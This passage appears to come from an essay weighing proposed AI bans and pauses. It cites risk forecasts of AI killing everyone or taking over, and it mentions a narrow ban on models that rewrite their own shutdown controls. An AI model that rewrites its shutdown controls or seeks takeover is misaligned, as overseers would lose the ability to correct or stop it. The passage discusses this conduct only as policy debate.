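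Supporters reply that not acting could do much more harm. Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Tegmark thinks the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" in an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that even success would give a handful of people more power than anyone in history.

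These are careful guesses, and they vary widely. But the objection about growth is much weaker against a narrow rule than a broad one. A ban on models that rewrite their own shutdown controls would cost the economy very little. MIRI's treaty would leave today's models in use, while S. 5493, as written, might not.

Supporters also say that there is no time to perfect a definition. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects such rapid progress that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Christiano has called for a pause. If forecasts like these are roughly right, a legislature that spends three years on its wording will finish too late. A pause with a fixed end date would need a less exact boundary than a permanent ban, because any mistake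 in the definition would lapse when the pause ended.
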